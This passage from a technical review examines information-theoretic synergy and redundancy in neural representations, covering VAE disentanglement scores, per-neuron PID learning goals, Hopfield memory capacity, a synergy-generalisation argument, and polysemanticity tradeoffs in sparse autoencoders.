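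Different activation functions in the two encoders, or incomplete training, may explain why the binary version has a lower error than the plain autoencoder. Fixing the decoder's weights by formula cannot by itself improve the fit to the training words, because the plain autoencoder's decoder has the same form and training could set its weights freely. The binary version also does better on new combinations, almost entirely because it fits the training words better. The error rises by 33 to 38 between training words and new combinations for every method, including the binary version, where it rises by 35.

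Even when the method minimises synergy about pixels, it leaves synergy about other targets. If three on-off units encode eight equally common letters, each unit gives 0.14 bits about whether the letter is a "t". Together they give 0.54 bits, which is 0.13 more than the sum of their separate contributions. A code this compact has to be synergistic about individual letters. Removing that synergy would take a separate unit for each letter in each of the three positions, or 24 units instead of nine.

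### Why independent units are a different goal

Independent component analysis and InfoMax look for units that are statistically independent. In this test, English words that begin with "t" are especially likely to have "h" as their second letter, so units that each follow one letter position are statistically dependent. A method that requires independence must therefore mix the positions. Independence also does not limit synergy, as the exclusive-or example showed.

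The same difficulty affects variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which the encoder produces a probability distribution for each latent unit and training penalises distributions that stray from a fixed reference, usually a bell curve (Gaussian). The β-VAE, a common variant, strengthens this penalty. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, point out that this sacrifices reconstruction quality for better-separated units. They propose FactorVAE, which instead adds a penalty on statistical dependence among the units. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that, in the typical Gaussian setting, rotating the latent units leaves the β-VAE's objective unchanged, so the objective gives no reason to expect the original units to be more meaningful than the rotated ones.

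A 2019 method, the non-synergistic variational autoencoder, extended synergy reduction to VAEs by adding a penalty on synergy. In *Auto Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), from Ver Steeg's group, instead built an objective on total correlation. They found that this objective is equivalent to the ordinary VAE's under certain conditions.

### Scoring representations by their atoms

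Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, asked how the information about a known property of an image, such as an object's size, is divided between one latent unit and all the others. Ideally it would all be unique to one unit. A popular earlier score, the mutual information gap, compares the best unit with the second-best. Tokui and Sato's score, UniBound, compares the best unit with all the other units together:

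UniBound for property *y* = max over units of [I(best unit; y) − I(all other units; y)] / H(y)

with negative differences counted as zero, and then averages over the properties. The difference equals the best unit's unique information minus the unique information of the rest, so it is a lower limit on the best unit's unique information in any decomposition without negative atoms.

The two scores give different results when a representation contains hidden copies. Tokui and Sato took five units that each encode one property with a little noise, and appended a rotated copy of all five. As the copy becomes clearer, the mutual information gap drops by only about a tenth, because each rotated unit mixes several properties and so carries less information about any one of them than the original unit does. UniBound drops to zero, because the copy as a whole contains all the information in the original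 units. In a synergistic version, they added random noise to the five units and stored the noise in extra units, so that subtracting it recovers the original values exactly. Both scores fall, so the mutual information gap already detects this form of synergy.

Tokui and Sato then trained four kinds of VAE, each with six latent units, on two collections of computer-generated images. FactorVAE had a higher mutual information gap than the β-VAE on the simpler collection but a low UniBound, because it encoded properties redundantly across several units. They suspect that its estimate of dependence missed relationships among more than two units. β-TCVAE, which also penalises dependence between units, separated position and size well but encoded orientation synergistically.

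UniBound suits images like these, where the properties vary independently. On the word images, it would penalize even a perfect letter-by-letter code, because the other two letters give some information about each letter.

### Giving each neuron its own goal

The synergy-minimising autoencoder still has one objective for the whole network. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, instead train each neuron separately on a weighted sum of information atoms:

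G = Σ γ_α · Π_α

Here Π_α is the amount of information in atom α and γ_α is a weight the researcher chooses. The sources are the neuron's inputs, grouped into classes, and the target is its output. The method uses the shared-exclusions measure because it is differentiable, so each neuron can adjust its connections by following the gradient of G.

With two classes of input, the image and its correct label, the natural goal is to maximise the redundancy between them, so that a neuron passes on only what they have in common. But every neuron then learns much the same thing. In *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024), Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues added a third class, the outputs of other neurons in the layer. Three classes give 18 atoms, plus a term for the neuron's randomness. They trained neurons to maximise the atom for information available from the image and from the label but not from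 the other neurons.

With 100 hidden neurons, this goal gave 92.8% accuracy on handwritten digits. A search over all the weights raised this to 94.9%, the same as ordinary training at that size. With 2,000 neurons, the local method reached 97.5% and ordinary training 98.0%. On CIFAR-10, the colour photographs from Ehrlich's experiments, 100 neurons reached 42.5% with a newly optimised goal and 42.2% with ordinary training. Both figures are low because the network has a single small hidden layer.

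The search optimised only accuracy, but the weights it found discouraged some synergy. One penalised information that a neuron can obtain only by combining the image with either the label or its neighbours' outputs. For the photographs, the most important weights favoured redundancy between neurons over uniqueness.

This is synergy among one neuron's inputs about that neuron's output, and it does not settle whether a researcher could read a concept from the neuron. Schneider and colleagues similarly say that their method shows what kind of processing a class of problems needs, not how a network solves a specific task. The drawbacks at this scale are modest, but the main results come from networks with one hidden layer of neurons that have two output states. The best versions also feed the label directly to the hidden layer during training, and accuracy with 100 neurons was lower when feedback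 from the output layer replaced the label.

### Redundancy as a goal in a memory network

A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s and tries to recover a whole pattern from a damaged one. Each neuron repeatedly sets its state according to a weighted sum of the others' states. The classical training rule strengthens connections between neurons that have the same state in a pattern, and can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, found that below this limit, the input from the other neurons and the correct state are highly redundant, meaning they provide much of the same information about a neuron's output.

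Training each neuron to maximise that redundancy raised capacity to 1.59 patterns per neuron, so a network of 100 neurons can store 159 patterns instead of 14. The theoretical limit for this type of network is 2 patterns per neuron.

The result can also be achieved without PID. Maximising the ordinary mutual information between a neuron's output and its correct state gave a capacity of 1.62. Blümel and colleagues argue that this goal works because it implicitly raises redundancy, and they show that redundancy falls when the network is overloaded, at the same point that recall fails. Penalising synergy seems to matter little. Networks trained on the goal "redundancy minus synergy" stored no patterns. Of two tuned goals, one strongly penalised synergy and reached 1.68, and the other slightly rewarded it and reached 1.70.

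The extra capacity is also of limited use for recovering damaged patterns. Blümel and colleagues measured capacity by starting the network in a stored pattern and checking that it stayed there. Above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, networks trained with any of the methods they compared could repair at most very slight damage to a pattern.

The redundancy here is between a neuron's total input and its correct state, and it is compatible with strong synergy between neurons. Suppose 100 neurons store random patterns, all equally likely, and the target is the state of one neuron. Each other neuron gives about 1/(2m · ln 2) bits about it by chance, where *m* is the number of patterns. With 14 patterns, that is 0.05 bits each, and the 99 contributions add up to about 5 bits about a state that holds only 1, so the code is heavily redundant. With 159 patterns, each neuron gives 0.0045 bits and the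 sum is 0.45 bits, yet the 99 neurons together determine the state completely, which leaves a net synergy of about 0.55 bits. By this estimate, redundancy gives way to synergy at about 71 patterns, so a network that stores many more patterns than that has to rely on synergy between neurons.

### The argument that synergy helps generalisation

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi argue for maximising synergy. Their argument concerns the whole-minus-sum synergy of an input *X* and independent noise ε about *f*, a function of both.

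If two functions have the same total information, the more synergistic one must have a smaller sum of I(f;X) and I(f;ε). Both terms are supposed to harm generalisation, I(f;X) because it reflects memorised detail of the input and I(f;ε) because it reflects sensitivity to noise.

High synergy does not by itself make a function useful for classification. If *f* is the exclusive-or of a binary input and a random bit, its synergy is as high as possible, but its output carries no information about the input and so can't be used to classify it. The researchers acknowledge that most synergistic functions are irrelevant to a given task, so their objective also includes the mutual information between predictions and correct answers.

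They tested the idea on image classifiers of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, trained on randomly cropped and flipped photographs. They estimated the share of each network's output information that depends on the cropping and flipping once the image is known, I(f;ε|X)/I(f;X,ε). Networks with a higher share had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79. But this share includes unique information from the cropping and flipping as well as synergy, so a network whose output encoded only how an image had been cropped would score highly. We also can't conclude from the correlation that synergy caused the better generalisation.

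Their own synergy measure, for *N* input features and an output *Y*, is

I(all features;Y) − average over features of [I(that feature;Y) + I(all the others;Y)]

This equals (v̄ − r̄) · I/N, where v̄ and r̄ are the degrees of vulnerability and redundancy that Gutknecht and colleagues defined, and I/N is the information per feature. It is therefore 0 for exclusive-or with spare copies, where both degrees are 0 even though there is synergy.

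Westphal and colleagues and Ver Steeg and colleagues make opposite recommendations, but these conflict less than they appear to. Westphal and colleagues want a network to combine its inputs, while Ver Steeg and colleagues want each hidden unit to be informative about what is being predicted. A network can do both, as in the earlier example where a single hidden neuron holds the exclusive-or of two inputs. Ver Steeg and colleagues make a similar distinction between their work and integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that favours systems in which the whole exceeds the sum of the parts. That theory concerns synergy within a system, which can be high even when synergy about a particular prediction is low.

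Evidence that removing synergy hurts performance would be a more direct reason to keep it inside a network. The best candidate is the finding that training a language model's most synergistic attention heads improved its mathematics more than training other heads did, but this finding has the alternative explanations already described.

### The price of units with one meaning

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can give each concept its own latent, but this too involves a tradeoff with sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) compare rate (the average number of active latents), distortion (the reconstruction error) and polysemanticity (how far the latents' directions are, on average, from the direction of any single true concept). They prove that requiring less polysemanticity can never lower the best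 achievable rate or distortion. This result follows from the definitions, since adding a restriction can't improve the best option.

The more informative results come from a simplified model in which concepts are either present or absent and have directions at right angles to one another. If every latent stands for one concept, then

rate + distortion = average number of concepts present

because each active latent removes exactly one unit of error. Latents that stand for several concepts can do better than this. Suppose 30% of texts mention both Paris and France, 5% mention only Paris, 5% mention only France, 40% contain computer code and the rest contain none of these. The SAE has room for two latents.

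| Latents | Rate | Distortion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France"; "code" | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| "Paris and France together"; "code" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "Paris"; "France"; "code" (three latents) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The joint latent beats the best pair of single-concept latents on both rate and distortion. A third latent removes the distortion but raises the rate from 0.70 to 1.10, so a larger SAE doesn't avoid the tradeoff. Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that the tradeoff depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. In a simulation with 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space, tightening the limit on polysemanticity also worsened the achievable rate and distortion. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without worsening either one requires different training data.

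Whether the joint latent is a defect depends on the list of concepts. A person might regard "a text about Paris and France" as a single topic, just as speakers of the grue language have one word for something that takes two facts to describe in English. The joint latent also involves no synergy, since it gives information about both concepts by itself.

The cost can also take the form of extra neurons, as in the sparse transformer that Korznikov and colleagues trained.

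It is difficult to tell whether these drawbacks are worth accepting, because nobody can observe a language model's true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues examined nine standard measures of SAE quality, using published SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They compared pairs in which one SAE had fewer active latents or less error than the other, and was no worse on either. By their reasoning, the better SAE should be the more polysemantic. A measure that ranks every such pair as they predict would score 0 on their test, and random rankings would score 0.5. Automated interpretability, in which a language model describes and checks each latent, scored 0.89 for one type of SAE and 0.99 for another. Sparse probing had the best score for the first type, 0.35.

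They take this as evidence that the measures do not track polysemanticity. But their theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within each budget, while the published SAEs were trained for sparsity and reconstruction. An SAE with more active latents and more error may be a worse SAE that is also harder to interpret. If so, an accurate measure would fail the test.
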